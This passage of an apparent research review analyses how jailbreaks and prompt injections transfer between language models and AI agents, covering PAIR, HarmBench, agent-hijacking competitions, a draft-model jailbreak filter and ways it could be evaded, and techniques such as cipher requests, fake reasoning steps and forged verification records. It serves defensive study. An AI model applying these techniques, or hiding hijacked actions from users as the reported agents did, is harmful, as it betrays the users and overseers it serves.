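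The same uncertainty affects the main disagreement. In the study by Djilani and colleagues, a momentum attack beat the undefended ResNet-50 in 51.6% of cases when crafted on the undefended source and 16.0% when crafted on the hardened one. If the attack nearly always fooled the undefended source, then about 52% of the attacks that fooled that source also beat the ResNet-50. The hardened source could match this rate only if at most 31% of the attacks fooled it and nearly all the attacks that beat the ResNet-50 were among them. The first condition is plausible at this budget, given that PGD beat Wang's hardened ResNet-50 32.2% of the time. The second is harder to meet, because some attacks that fail on a hardened source still beat an undefended target.

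The way of counting should matter much less for Awad and colleagues. Their hardened sources had almost no resistance left at 16/255, so nearly every attack must have worked on its source, and the two rates would be almost the same. Part of the disagreement between the studies may therefore come from including failed attacks at small budgets, where attacks on hardened sources often fail.

The studies therefore don't show which source is better for an attacker who has to limit attempts on an undefended target. If the attacker is limited mainly by computing time, the per-attempt rates at small budgets clearly favour undefended sources.

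## Jailbreak transfer between chat models

The main studies of jailbreak transfer found much more transfer down than up, but they give far less support to the idea that an attacker should search on the most robust model available. They compare finished chat models, which differ in developer, size and ability as well as in safety training. With image classifiers, a researcher can instead train hardened and undefended copies of the same network and compare them as sources of attacks.

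### Early transfer tables

PAIR was one of the first methods to automate jailbreaking without access to a model's weights. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, had one language model write prompts, send them to the target and revise them based on the answers. PAIR made up to 90 queries for each of 100 harmful requests. They then took the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 or on Vicuna, an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, and tried them on other models. The table gives success rates in percent.

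| Target | PAIR run directly on the target | Prompts that beat GPT-4 | Prompts that beat Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | 71 | – |
| GPT-4 | 48 | – | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 65 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 44 | 25 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jailbreak prompts transferred from GPT-4 down to Vicuna 2.6 times as often as from Vicuna up to GPT-4. Prompts that jailbroke GPT-4 were also more effective against GPT-3.5 and Gemini, as expected if testing prompts on a stronger model filters out weak ones.

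Attacking Vicuna, the weaker model, produced at least as many transferable jailbreaks as attacking GPT-4, although a smaller share of Vicuna's jailbreaks transferred. Of the 88 prompts that beat Vicuna, 46 also worked on GPT-3.5 and 22 on Gemini. Of the 48 that beat GPT-4, 31 worked on GPT-3.5 and 21 on Gemini. Vicuna also took fewer queries, at about 10 per successful jailbreak compared with 24 for GPT-4.

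The prompts that beat GPT-4 may also have been for easier requests, since Chao and colleagues didn't compare the two sources request by request.

Prompts from either source rarely worked on the most robust targets. At most one prompt from each source worked on Llama 2, one on Claude 1 and none on Claude 2. The attack method made a larger difference on targets of middling robustness. Chao and colleagues also ran GCG, a gradient-based search that usually produces unreadable text, on Vicuna. GCG's prompts worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% of the time on GPT-4 and Gemini, where PAIR's prompts from Vicuna worked 27% and 25% of the time. Chao and colleagues suggest that readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because developers train them on similar data.

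Four months later, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Two of the methods were transfer attacks, but the study compared methods and targets, not source models, so it can't show whether a stronger source would have produced better attacks. It does show that models are hard to rank by strength. Within six model families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. All the models were vulnerable to at least one attack, though each attack did badly against at least one model.

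Mazeika and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model against GCG to make it more robust. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on the Llama 2 model of the same size. But Llama 2 was more robust on average across a wider set of attacks. The training helped least against attacks that differed most from GCG, including PAIR.

### Robustness depends on the attack

More recent models show the same problem on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench. The table shows the percent success rates of three attacks and the average rate across all 13.

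| Attack | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-v3 | Qwen2.5-Max | Claude 3.7 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 83.0 | 66.0 | 86.5 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 68.5 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 95.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| CipherChat | 9.5 | 20.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 42.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 59.2 | 41.6 | 61.6 | 35.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 |

On average, Claude 3.7 is more robust than Qwen2.5-Max. But ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as a different task, succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 and never on Qwen2.5-Max. Claude 3.7 is the weaker model against that attack, so transfer from Qwen2.5-Max to Claude 3.7 would be downward. LLM-Adaptive, an automated search, almost never succeeded on either model, though it succeeded more than 90% of the time on all four older models tested. CipherChat, which writes the request in a cipher, worked on Claude 3.7 more than four times as often as on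 GPT-3.5.

Even for a single attack, the ranking of models can change with the requests. Xu and colleagues wrote a second set of goals with as little overlap with HarmBench as possible. On these, ReNeLLM succeeded 36% of the time on Claude 3.7 and 66% on Qwen2.5-Max, the reverse of the first result. LLM-Adaptive's success rate rose from 0% to 74% on Qwen2.5-Max but hardly changed on DeepSeek-v3 (99% and 98%). The new goals alone are unlikely to explain the jump on Qwen2.5-Max. The provider's filters may have differed between the two tests, but Xu and colleagues don't discuss this.

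They also fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench, to see whether newer models were robust only because their developers had trained them on the same goals. Fine-tuning cut the average success rate on HarmBench by 27.9 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate fell from 87.5% to 6% for GPTFuzzer and from 82% to 62% for ReNeLLM, but rose from 14% to 38% for CipherChat. Xu and colleagues didn't compare transfer from the original and fine-tuned versions, which would have been an ideal test of how hardening a source model affects transfer.

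### The transfer ratio

For their transfer test, Xu and colleagues built attacks on DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tried these attacks on three fairly small models: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, where the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. They summarise the results with a transfer ratio:

$$\gamma=\frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attack's success rate on the source, and $\eta$ is the success rate of the same attacks on the target. Both rates are out of all attacks tried, so $\eta$ is a per-attempt transfer rate. The table gives averages over the sources and targets, with the highest ratios first.

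| Attack | Transfer ratio $\gamma$ | Transfer rate $\eta$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 2.62 | 11.42 |
| PAIR | 1.34 | 28.37 |
| Flip | 1.32 | 22.92 |
| Multijail | 0.95 | 19.15 |
| PAP | 0.90 | 35.83 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.65 | 30.00 |
| ActorBreaker | 0.62 | 30.59 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 0.46 | 43.42 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.43 | 32.25 |
| BON | 0.42 | 4.08 |
| CodeAttacker | 0.42 | 18.04 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.31 | 7.84 |
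| CipherChat | 0.14 | 3.73 |

For PAIR, Flip and DrAttack, $\gamma$ is above 1, which means that on average the attacks did better on the target than on the model they came from. A per-success transfer rate can never exceed 1. To see how $\gamma$ can, let $p$ be the per-success rate, and let $q$ be the share of attacks that failed on the source but beat the target anyway. Then

$$\eta=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q,\qquad \gamma=p+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,q$$

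When the source is hard to attack, $\alpha$ is small and the second term can become very large. DrAttack succeeded against Claude 3.7 2.5% of the time, so $q$ is multiplied by 39. If 5% of the failed attacks worked on the target ($q = 0.05$), they would add almost 2 to the ratio. With DeepSeek-v3 as the source, where DrAttack succeeded 49.5% of the time, the same 5% would add about 0.05.

A high ratio therefore doesn't mean an attack transfers well. DrAttack has the highest ratio of the 13 attacks but only the tenth-highest transfer rate. LLM-Adaptive has the highest transfer rate and a ratio below one half, because it nearly always beat three of the four sources.

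Xu and colleagues suggest that ratios above 1 arise when the source has better safeguards than the target, so attacks that fail on the source still succeed on the target. This is plausible, but the averages don't show which source the transferred attacks came from. Even if attacks built on Claude 3.7 worked no more often on the target than those built on Llama-3-8B, Claude 3.7 would still have the higher ratio for most attacks, because fewer attacks succeed on it.

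The averages also don't quite fit the rest of the data. In the main results, Flip's lowest success rate on any of the four sources is 19.5%. Its average transfer rate is 22.92%, so its average ratio can be at most 22.92/19.5, or 1.18, but the table gives 1.32. An appendix lists Flip's success rate on Claude 3.7 as 5%, not the 26.5% in the main results, which could explain the difference.

Whether a ReNeLLM or PAIR attack counts as a success on its source model also depends heavily on which prompt the method happens to produce. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts with each method for each of 12 requests. The ten prompts included both successes and failures on all 12 requests for ReNeLLM, on nine for PAIR and on one for LLM-Adaptive.

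Because all three targets were fairly small, the study hardly tested upward transfer. It also gives no success rates for direct attacks on those targets, so there is no baseline for judging how much transfer to expect.

A less robust target can also be less capable, which may protect it from some attacks. CipherChat succeeded against DeepSeek-v3 and Claude 3.7 about 40% of the time but had the lowest transfer rate of any attack. The small target models may have been unable to read the encoded requests.

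### A matrix sorted by robustness

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) report a transfer rate for every pair among four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 70B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They used one automated attack throughout and counted a transfer as successful if a judge rated the answer at least 4 on a harm scale from 0 to 5. The table gives the rates in percent and orders the models from least to most robust, based on the average success of the five attacks they ran directly on each model.

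| Source ↓ / Target → | Qwen3-8B | Llama 70B | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64 | 16 | 2 |
| Llama 70B | 92 | – | 8 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | 70 | – | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 46 | 72 | – |

In all six pairs, attacks transferred down more than up, with averages of 72% and 20%. Sorting the models by size would have hidden this, because the 70B model was less robust than the 20B model. Its attacks worked on the 20B model only 8% of the time, which is upward transfer by robustness but would have counted as downward transfer by size.

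The columns show a different pattern. Against Qwen3-8B and Llama 70B, the most robust source, gpt-oss-120B, was the worst of the three available. Attacks from Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, succeeded against Llama 70B 64% of the time, compared with 46% for attacks from gpt-oss-120B. Against each gpt-oss model, the best source by far was the other gpt-oss model. Model family seems to have mattered more than robustness, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar internal representations.

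The rates appear to be out of 50 attacks per source, so some of these gaps amount to only a few attacks. The 50 from gpt-oss-120B seem to include about five that never reached the threshold on that model. Leaving those out could raise its rates to at most 78% against Qwen3-8B and 51% against Llama 70B, which would still be the lowest in their columns. Another weakness is that gpt-oss-120B was also the main judge.

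The robust source model also took more attempts to jailbreak. Within ten attempts, the attack succeeded on every request against Qwen3-8B but on 40% against gpt-oss-120B, where it reached 90% within 100 attempts. An attacker targeting Llama 70B would have spent more effort on gpt-oss-120B than on Qwen3-8B and got fewer working attacks.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their matrix supports using larger open models as stand-ins for other targets. Their stronger evidence is a test on closed models. They took 40 attacks that had earned the highest harm score on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five commercial models:

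| Closed target | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 |

Attacks can transfer from an open model to some closed ones. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss and the two GPT models, so similarities between them may have helped those attacks transfer, but that can't explain the result for Google's Gemini. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues didn't try attacks from the three less robust source models on the closed models, so their test can't show whether hardening an open model makes it a better surrogate, which is what matters for the risk of releasing one.

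At the highest harm score, all the rates were much lower. No pair of open models exceeded 24%, transfer into gpt-oss-120B was between 2% and 4%, and rates for the closed models ranged from 5% to 27.5%.

### Small models as jailbreak detectors

Downward transfer could also help defenders. If jailbreaks built for a large model also work on a tiny one, the tiny model can reveal them before the large one answers. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built a filter on this idea:

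1. A small draft model writes 20 answers to the user's prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, reads the prompt with each draft and labels it safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe, meaning at least four of the 20, the system refuses the request. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the large model.

The user never sees the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter. The two draft models in the main tests, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, are more than 500 times smaller than the largest models they protected.

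The design is a compromise between two existing kinds of filter. One kind checks only the prompt, which is fast but misses disguised requests. Used this way, Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of the jailbreaks that the AutoDAN method built against Llama-3-70B. The other kind also checks the large model's answer, so it has to wait for that answer. It took 101.6 seconds to block an AutoDAN attack on Llama-3-70B, compared with less than one second using the draft model.

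Cai and colleagues began by measuring how often jailbreaks built on three larger models also worked on six small ones, counting the share of all attempts that beat both the source and the target. With GCG, this share reached 88% in the best pair, while with AutoDAN it peaked at 53% and was mostly below 20%. Running GCG for longer on the large model didn't consistently help or hurt transfer, so there was no sign that the prompts became too specific to their source. Size alone didn't determine susceptibility, since SmolLM2-135M was much less susceptible than the older SmolLM-135M.

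The filter can work even when transfer is unreliable, because it needs only a few unsafe drafts. Ordinary prompts produced almost none, while many jailbreaks produced at least some. But this difference doesn't show that the jailbreaks transferred, because a tiny model with little safety training may write something unsafe whenever a prompt mentions a harmful subject, even without a jailbreak. To rule this out, Cai and colleagues would have needed to give the draft models the same harmful requests without the jailbreaks.

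With OPT-125M as the draft model, the filter reduced missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 applied only to the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG and 7.7% for AutoDAN. Compared with Llama Guard 2 applied to the large model's answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7%. A spread that wide means that in some settings the draft-model filter missed more jailbreaks than the slower Llama Guard 2 check.

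The filter let through 98% of ordinary prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. An appendix reports 95% at a threshold of 20%, although a higher threshold should block fewer prompts. If only ten in every 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a false-alarm rate of 2% means the filter will wrongly block about 200 harmless prompts while catching at most ten attacks. The harmless prompts in the test were everyday writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks. Harmless questions about subjects such as security or poisons might set off more false alarms.

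The design is most vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it and looks for prompts that work on the large model but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because a gradient-based search would be limited to the vocabulary both models share. They didn't test this, and the argument doesn't cover methods such as PAIR, which need neither gradients nor a shared vocabulary. Coded requests may get through even more easily. A draft model with 125 million parameters probably can't decode them, so its drafts would be harmless nonsense and the filter would pass the prompt on to the large model, which can decode it.

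## A prompt-injection competition against 13 AI agents

Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 source models in a public prompt-injection competition, while the jailbreak studies each compared two to four. Attacks found on the most robust model worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks found on one of the weakest models almost never worked on the most robust one. No other experiment on AI agents shows such a clear gap between downward and upward transfer. The models' failure rates alone would produce much of that gap, but they can't explain all of the results.

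### How the competition worked

Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack AI agents in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as a mailbox or an online shop in 18 scenarios, worked on a code repository in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. In each attempt, participants controlled one piece of text that the agent read, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to provoke, which is more than most real attackers know. The agent then had a single turn to respond.

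A successful attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without the user noticing. In 32 of the scenarios, a program compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it gave the attack away. Participants could see how the agent responded before asking for a verdict. They asked for 67,634 verdicts, and 8,648 of the attacks they submitted succeeded.

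The website replaced the models' names with random aliases that differed between participants, so nobody could choose a target by its reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly fail more often.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this 17-fold difference comes from the rule about secrecy. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its replies concealed the action in 53% of those cases. Opus's replies concealed it in 24% of cases, which implies that Opus carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts, about an eighth of Gemini's rate. An attack that hijacks Opus but shows up in its reply counts as a failure, which makes upward transfer look rarer than it would if only the action mattered.

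### The replay and its matrix

After the competition, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They ran each attack once on the 13 models, including the one it came from, and added two new targets, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that answers without first writing out its reasoning. The table shows the main results, with the most robust source model first.

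| Source of the attacks | Attacks replayed | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 in total | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

For nearly every target, the success rate rose with the robustness of the source model. This pattern matters more than the gap between downward and upward transfer because it compares rates per successful attack.

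The diagonal cells show how often attacks worked again on the model they were found on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half did, about the same as for weak models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL. This suggests that the successful attacks on robust models did not work mostly by luck. If every attempt on Opus had had the same 0.5% chance of success, only about 0.5% of the successful attacks would have worked a second time.

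Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, and that most models share these weaknesses. They suggest that attacks on weak models often use simpler tricks that stronger models resist. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to plan the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

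Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, goes further and argues that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. This claim is too strong for any single attack. At least one model resisted 56% of the attacks from Opus it faced, so at most 44% of those attacks can have beaten all the other models in the replay. An attacker with several such attacks would have better odds of beating them all.

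### What the failure rates predict

CAISI compares downward transfer with upward transfer, but the models' failure rates alone would produce a large gap between the two. Across all 2,679 attacks, Opus failed 2.5% of the time and Qwen3 VL 53%. Even if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, the upward transfer rate would be 2.5% and the downward rate 53%.

| | Predicted from failure rates alone | Observed |
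|---|---|---|
| Attacks from Opus on Qwen3 VL | 53% | between 44% and 81% |
| Attacks from Qwen3 VL on Opus | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 50.5 | between 44 and 81 |

The failure rates therefore predict at least 62% of the gap (50.5 out of 81 points) and possibly all of it. The identity for a shared pool of attacks gives a downward rate 21 times the upward rate. It doesn't hold exactly for this matrix, because the rows group attacks by the model on which participants found them, not by the replay results. But it shows that a large gap was almost certain because Opus was so much more robust than Qwen.

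Qwen's attacks transferred up to Opus even less often than predicted. At a 2.5% success rate, about seven of the 276 attacks should have beaten Opus. The reported rate was 0%, which after rounding means at most one did. But the 2.5% average includes reruns of Opus's own attacks and the fairly successful attacks from Sonnet. Without those, the average success rate on Opus is about 1%, which predicts about three successes. So Qwen's attacks were not clearly worse against Opus than attacks from the remaining models.

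### Different sources against the same target

Attacks found on a more robust model still succeed more often when the target is the same. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks found on Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time, while those found on Qwen succeeded 1% of the time. Sonnet and Opus come from the same developer, which could explain some of this difference. But sharing a model family isn't enough for good transfer, since attacks found on Claude Haiku 4.5, a third model in the family, succeeded against Opus at most 10% of the time.

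Gemini 3 Pro provides a cleaner test because nobody attacked it in the competition, so the pool contained no attacks designed for it, and because it comes from a different developer than Opus. Attacks in the pool worked on it 16% of the time overall, while those found on Opus worked at least 44% of the time, or at least 2.75 times as often.

The advantage of attacks from robust models is less certain against the weakest targets. The pool of attacks as a whole succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen and 51% of the time against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, and both figures are within the range for attacks from Opus. A robust source therefore helps most clearly when the target is fairly robust too. Similarly, in the experiments with image classifiers, attacks from hardened models consistently did better against hardened targets but not always against undefended ones.

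A higher transfer rate also doesn't make Opus the more efficient model to practise on. A thousand attempts on Opus produced about five successful attacks, two to four of which would work on any given other model. The same number of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 85, so Gemini would have been just as productive if only 5% of those transferred to the same target.

### How much 44 attacks can show

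Only 44 attacks represent the most robust source, so the rates in its row are imprecise. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ attacks, the Wilson interval gives a range that should contain the true rate 95% of the time:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

With $n = 44$, a rate of 44% gives an interval of 30% to 59%, and a rate of 81% gives 67% to 90%. Neither percentage can come from exactly 44 attacks, because 19 successes round to 43% and 20 to 45%, while 35 round to 80% and 36 to 82%. These two cells probably belong to models that can't read images, which the researchers tested without the computer-use scenarios. If so, the rates come from fewer than 44 attacks, and their intervals are slightly wider.

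The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, but several came from the same scenario. If the 44 attacks came from 13 scenarios, the average is 3.4 per scenario. Suppose that outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The 44 attacks then carry about as much information as

$$\frac{44}{1+(3.4-1)\times 0.5}=20$$

independent ones, and the intervals widen to 25–65% and 59–93%. Even the lowest of these figures is above the 16% that the whole pool achieved on Gemini 3 Pro, and far above the 1% that attacks from Qwen achieved on Sonnet. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the main pattern. But the data are too thin to say which of the other models is most exposed to attacks from Opus.

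More robust models would make this problem worse, because fewer attacks succeed against them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. A competition that included it would need many more attempts to find even 44 successful attacks on it.

### Easy scenarios

Opus failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and these may be the easier ones to attack. Another four scenarios came from a pilot round, so the attacks found on Opus can cover at most 17 of the 41 scenarios. The 276 attacks found on Qwen must cover at least 31, because no scenario could supply more than nine of them.

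An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that successful attacks from any source model transfer to some target 60% of the time in 13 easy scenarios and 20% of the time in the other 24. Attacks from a source that fails equally often in all 37 scenarios would then transfer 34% of the time, while attacks from a source that fails only in the easy ones would transfer 60% of the time, even though they were no better.

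Other data suggest that tasks do differ this much in difficulty. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The actual rate for a hundred attempts is much lower, probably because some tasks were far harder than others.

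Easy scenarios could explain a good part of the high transfer rates for attacks found on Opus. They can't explain why attacks found on Qwen failed on Opus, since some of those attacks were in scenarios where Opus had failed. The researchers could check how much easy scenarios matter without new experiments by comparing attacks from different sources within each scenario. Sonnet, with 150 attacks, would be a useful second robust source.

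### Attacks that participants had already tried elsewhere

The learning that Dziemian and colleagues warn about would especially inflate measured downward transfer. If a participant developed an attack on a weak model, where attacks succeed quickly, and refined it until it also worked on Opus, the attack would be counted as one found on Opus.

The same text can also appear in the replay more than once, because the researchers removed duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario. If a participant beat both Qwen and Opus with the same text, it could enter the pool as an attack from each. A successful replay of the Opus copy on Qwen would then count as transfer, even though the same text had already beaten Qwen.

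Skill could have a similar effect. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. If mainly the best attackers beat Opus, their attacks might transfer well because of the attackers' skill. In a new competition, the organisers could remove both problems by randomly assigning each participant one model for the whole event. With the existing data, they could compare attacks by the same person and use the logs to exclude any attack that the person had first tried on another model.

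Human learning doesn't affect the results of automated attacks, and these results support the finding that attacks transfer poorly from weaker models to more robust ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG, the gradient-based search from the jailbreak experiments, to build injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The injections that succeeded on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

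However, the same injections worked between 24% and 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family that is almost 60 times as large. Their failure on the GPT and Claude models may therefore be due as much to the change of family as to robustness. The experiment had only one source model, so it can't show whether injections found on a robust model would have transferred more often. For transfer down to weaker models, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated attacker's injections succeed up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, but this could simply be because those models are weaker.

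### One replay, mostly without thinking

The researchers ran each attack only once on each model. This adds noise to every cell of the transfer matrix, and it probably understates how far a persistent attacker could get with attacks found on weaker models. An attack that works on Opus once in 50 tries would usually appear as a failure. Running each attack ten times on every model would show whether upward transfer is absent or only unreliable. It would also let the researchers compare attacks that were equally reliable on the models where they were found.

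Most models also ran with thinking turned off, so they answered without first writing out their reasoning. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. This setting could affect both which models seem robust and which attacks work. Attacks that insert fake reasoning steps had the highest success rate of any strategy in the competition, 4.3%, but Dziemian and colleagues don't know whether these attacks would work as well on models that write out their own reasoning.

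The effect of thinking seems to vary widely between models. Kimi K2 failed on 30% of the replayed attacks with thinking and 35% without. In an earlier competition, Gray Swan (2025) recorded attack success rates of 1.47% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and 1.61% without. But Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded 45 percentage points less often on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned on. A change that large could move a model from one end of the matrix to the other. Dziemian and colleagues plan to test models in both modes next time, which would show whether the pattern in the columns holds when the models are ranked again.

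### The 2025 competition

An earlier Gray Swan competition almost entirely avoids the problem of easy scenarios. It ran for a month in March and April 2025, with nearly 2,000 participants, 22 models and 44 scenarios, and every model failed in every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a replay of 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario. That is close to the maximum of 4,840, so robust and weak models supplied attacks on nearly the same mix of scenarios.

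The results still pointed the same way. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on many others, and weak models such as Llama 3.3 70B were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source. Models from the same developer also had similar weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the competition, Zou puts transfer between models at 15% to 50%. Easy scenarios therefore probably don't fully explain the 2026 pattern, although this competition didn't require attacks to stay hidden from the user.

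The earlier models also differed less in robustness. Gray Swan's attack success rates range from 1.47% to 6.49%, a ratio of 4.4, compared with 17 in 2026. Based on these rates alone, we would expect a smaller gap between downward and upward transfer.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* identifies Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as models whose attacks transferred especially well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most robust models, but o3 ranked only sixth, with an attack success rate of 2.50%. Carried-over attacks may again distort the result for o3, which joined late, when participants already had weeks of experience with the other models. Participants probably already knew that many of the 349 successful attacks on o3 worked on other models, which would make o3 look like an excellent source of transferable attacks however robust it was.

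The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes the published matrix as a heat map of twelve sources and twelve targets. The matrix has the same limit as the later one, since participants again moved freely between models. A comparison that excluded attacks previously used on other models would be especially informative for o3.

### A payment agent that few attacks could fool

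*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found far less transfer. In a public contest, participants tried to persuade a payment agent in a simulated bank to send money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke later replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. An attack succeeded if the agent paid a recipient that the rules didn't allow. The payment record showed whether this happened, so scoring didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

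The contest had five levels, but only Levels 2 to 4 allowed payments to some recipients and forbade others. These levels had 2,809 attacks. When Uchibeke replayed only the last message of each attack, 10 attacks succeeded, each on exactly one model. When he replayed the whole conversation, 73 attacks beat at least one model:

| Number of models beaten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
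| Number of attacks | 33 | 28 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

No attack beat more than five of the 14 models, which seems to contradict the broad transfer in the two competitions. But the models in this test rarely failed at all, and five of them never did. The 73 attacks account for 130 successes in about 37,500 replays of whole conversations, a rate of 0.35%. The average per-success transfer rate follows from the table. With $n_k$ attacks that beat exactly $k$ models, each success has $k-1$ matching successes among the 13 other models:

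$$\frac{\sum_k n_k\,k(k-1)}{13\sum_k n_k\,k}=\frac{160}{13\times130}\approx 9.5\%$$

So although transfer was rare, an attack that beat one model was about 27 times as likely as an average attack to beat another. The result for single messages is consistent with this. Single messages succeeded so rarely that, even with the same 27-fold increase, fewer than one of the 10 would be expected to beat a second model.

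But the 27-fold figure depends heavily on one technique. Of the 130 successes, 111 came from a group of attacks that included a forged record showing that the agent had already checked the recipient. These attacks came from eight sessions and affected seven models. The other 19 successes are too few to show whether other techniques transfer. Uchibeke also ran each attack only once per model and setting.

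Uchibeke founded the company that makes the payment check tested in the study, but the counts of models beaten come from payment records that he has released. A more important limit is that participants attacked one live agent and didn't search for attacks on each of the 14 models separately. The results are evidence against the idea that a successful attack usually works on every model, but Uchibeke doesn't test whether attacks transfer better from robust models than from weak ones.

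Level 5 had the opposite result. The agent had no permission to make payments, but it was instructed to call the payment tool anyway and told that a guard would stop the transfer. With the guard removed, 13 attacks beat 13 of the 14 models. Uchibeke attributes this to the instructions rather than the quality of the attacks. An easy task can make attacks transfer to almost every model, so the 13 scenarios in which Opus failed need a separate comparison.

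## Explanations for the direction of transfer

The targets' own failure rates account for much of the gap between downward and upward transfer, but not for why two sources give different results against the same target. An explanation for that difference has to fit two contrasting results. Attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust agent in the prompt-injection competition, worked on Gemini 3 Pro far more often than the average attack in the pool. But jailbreaks built on gpt-oss-120B, the most robust of four open-weight models, worked on Llama 70B less often than those built on Qwen3-8B, the least robust.

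Researchers have offered three main explanations. Weak attacks may fail on a robust source model, so the ones that succeed there are stronger. Attacks may instead transfer best between models that represent text in similar ways. Or breaking a hardened model may require finding basic flaws that all models share. Chance also plays a part, because two models trained in the same way still fail on somewhat different attacks.

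### Attack strength on one scale

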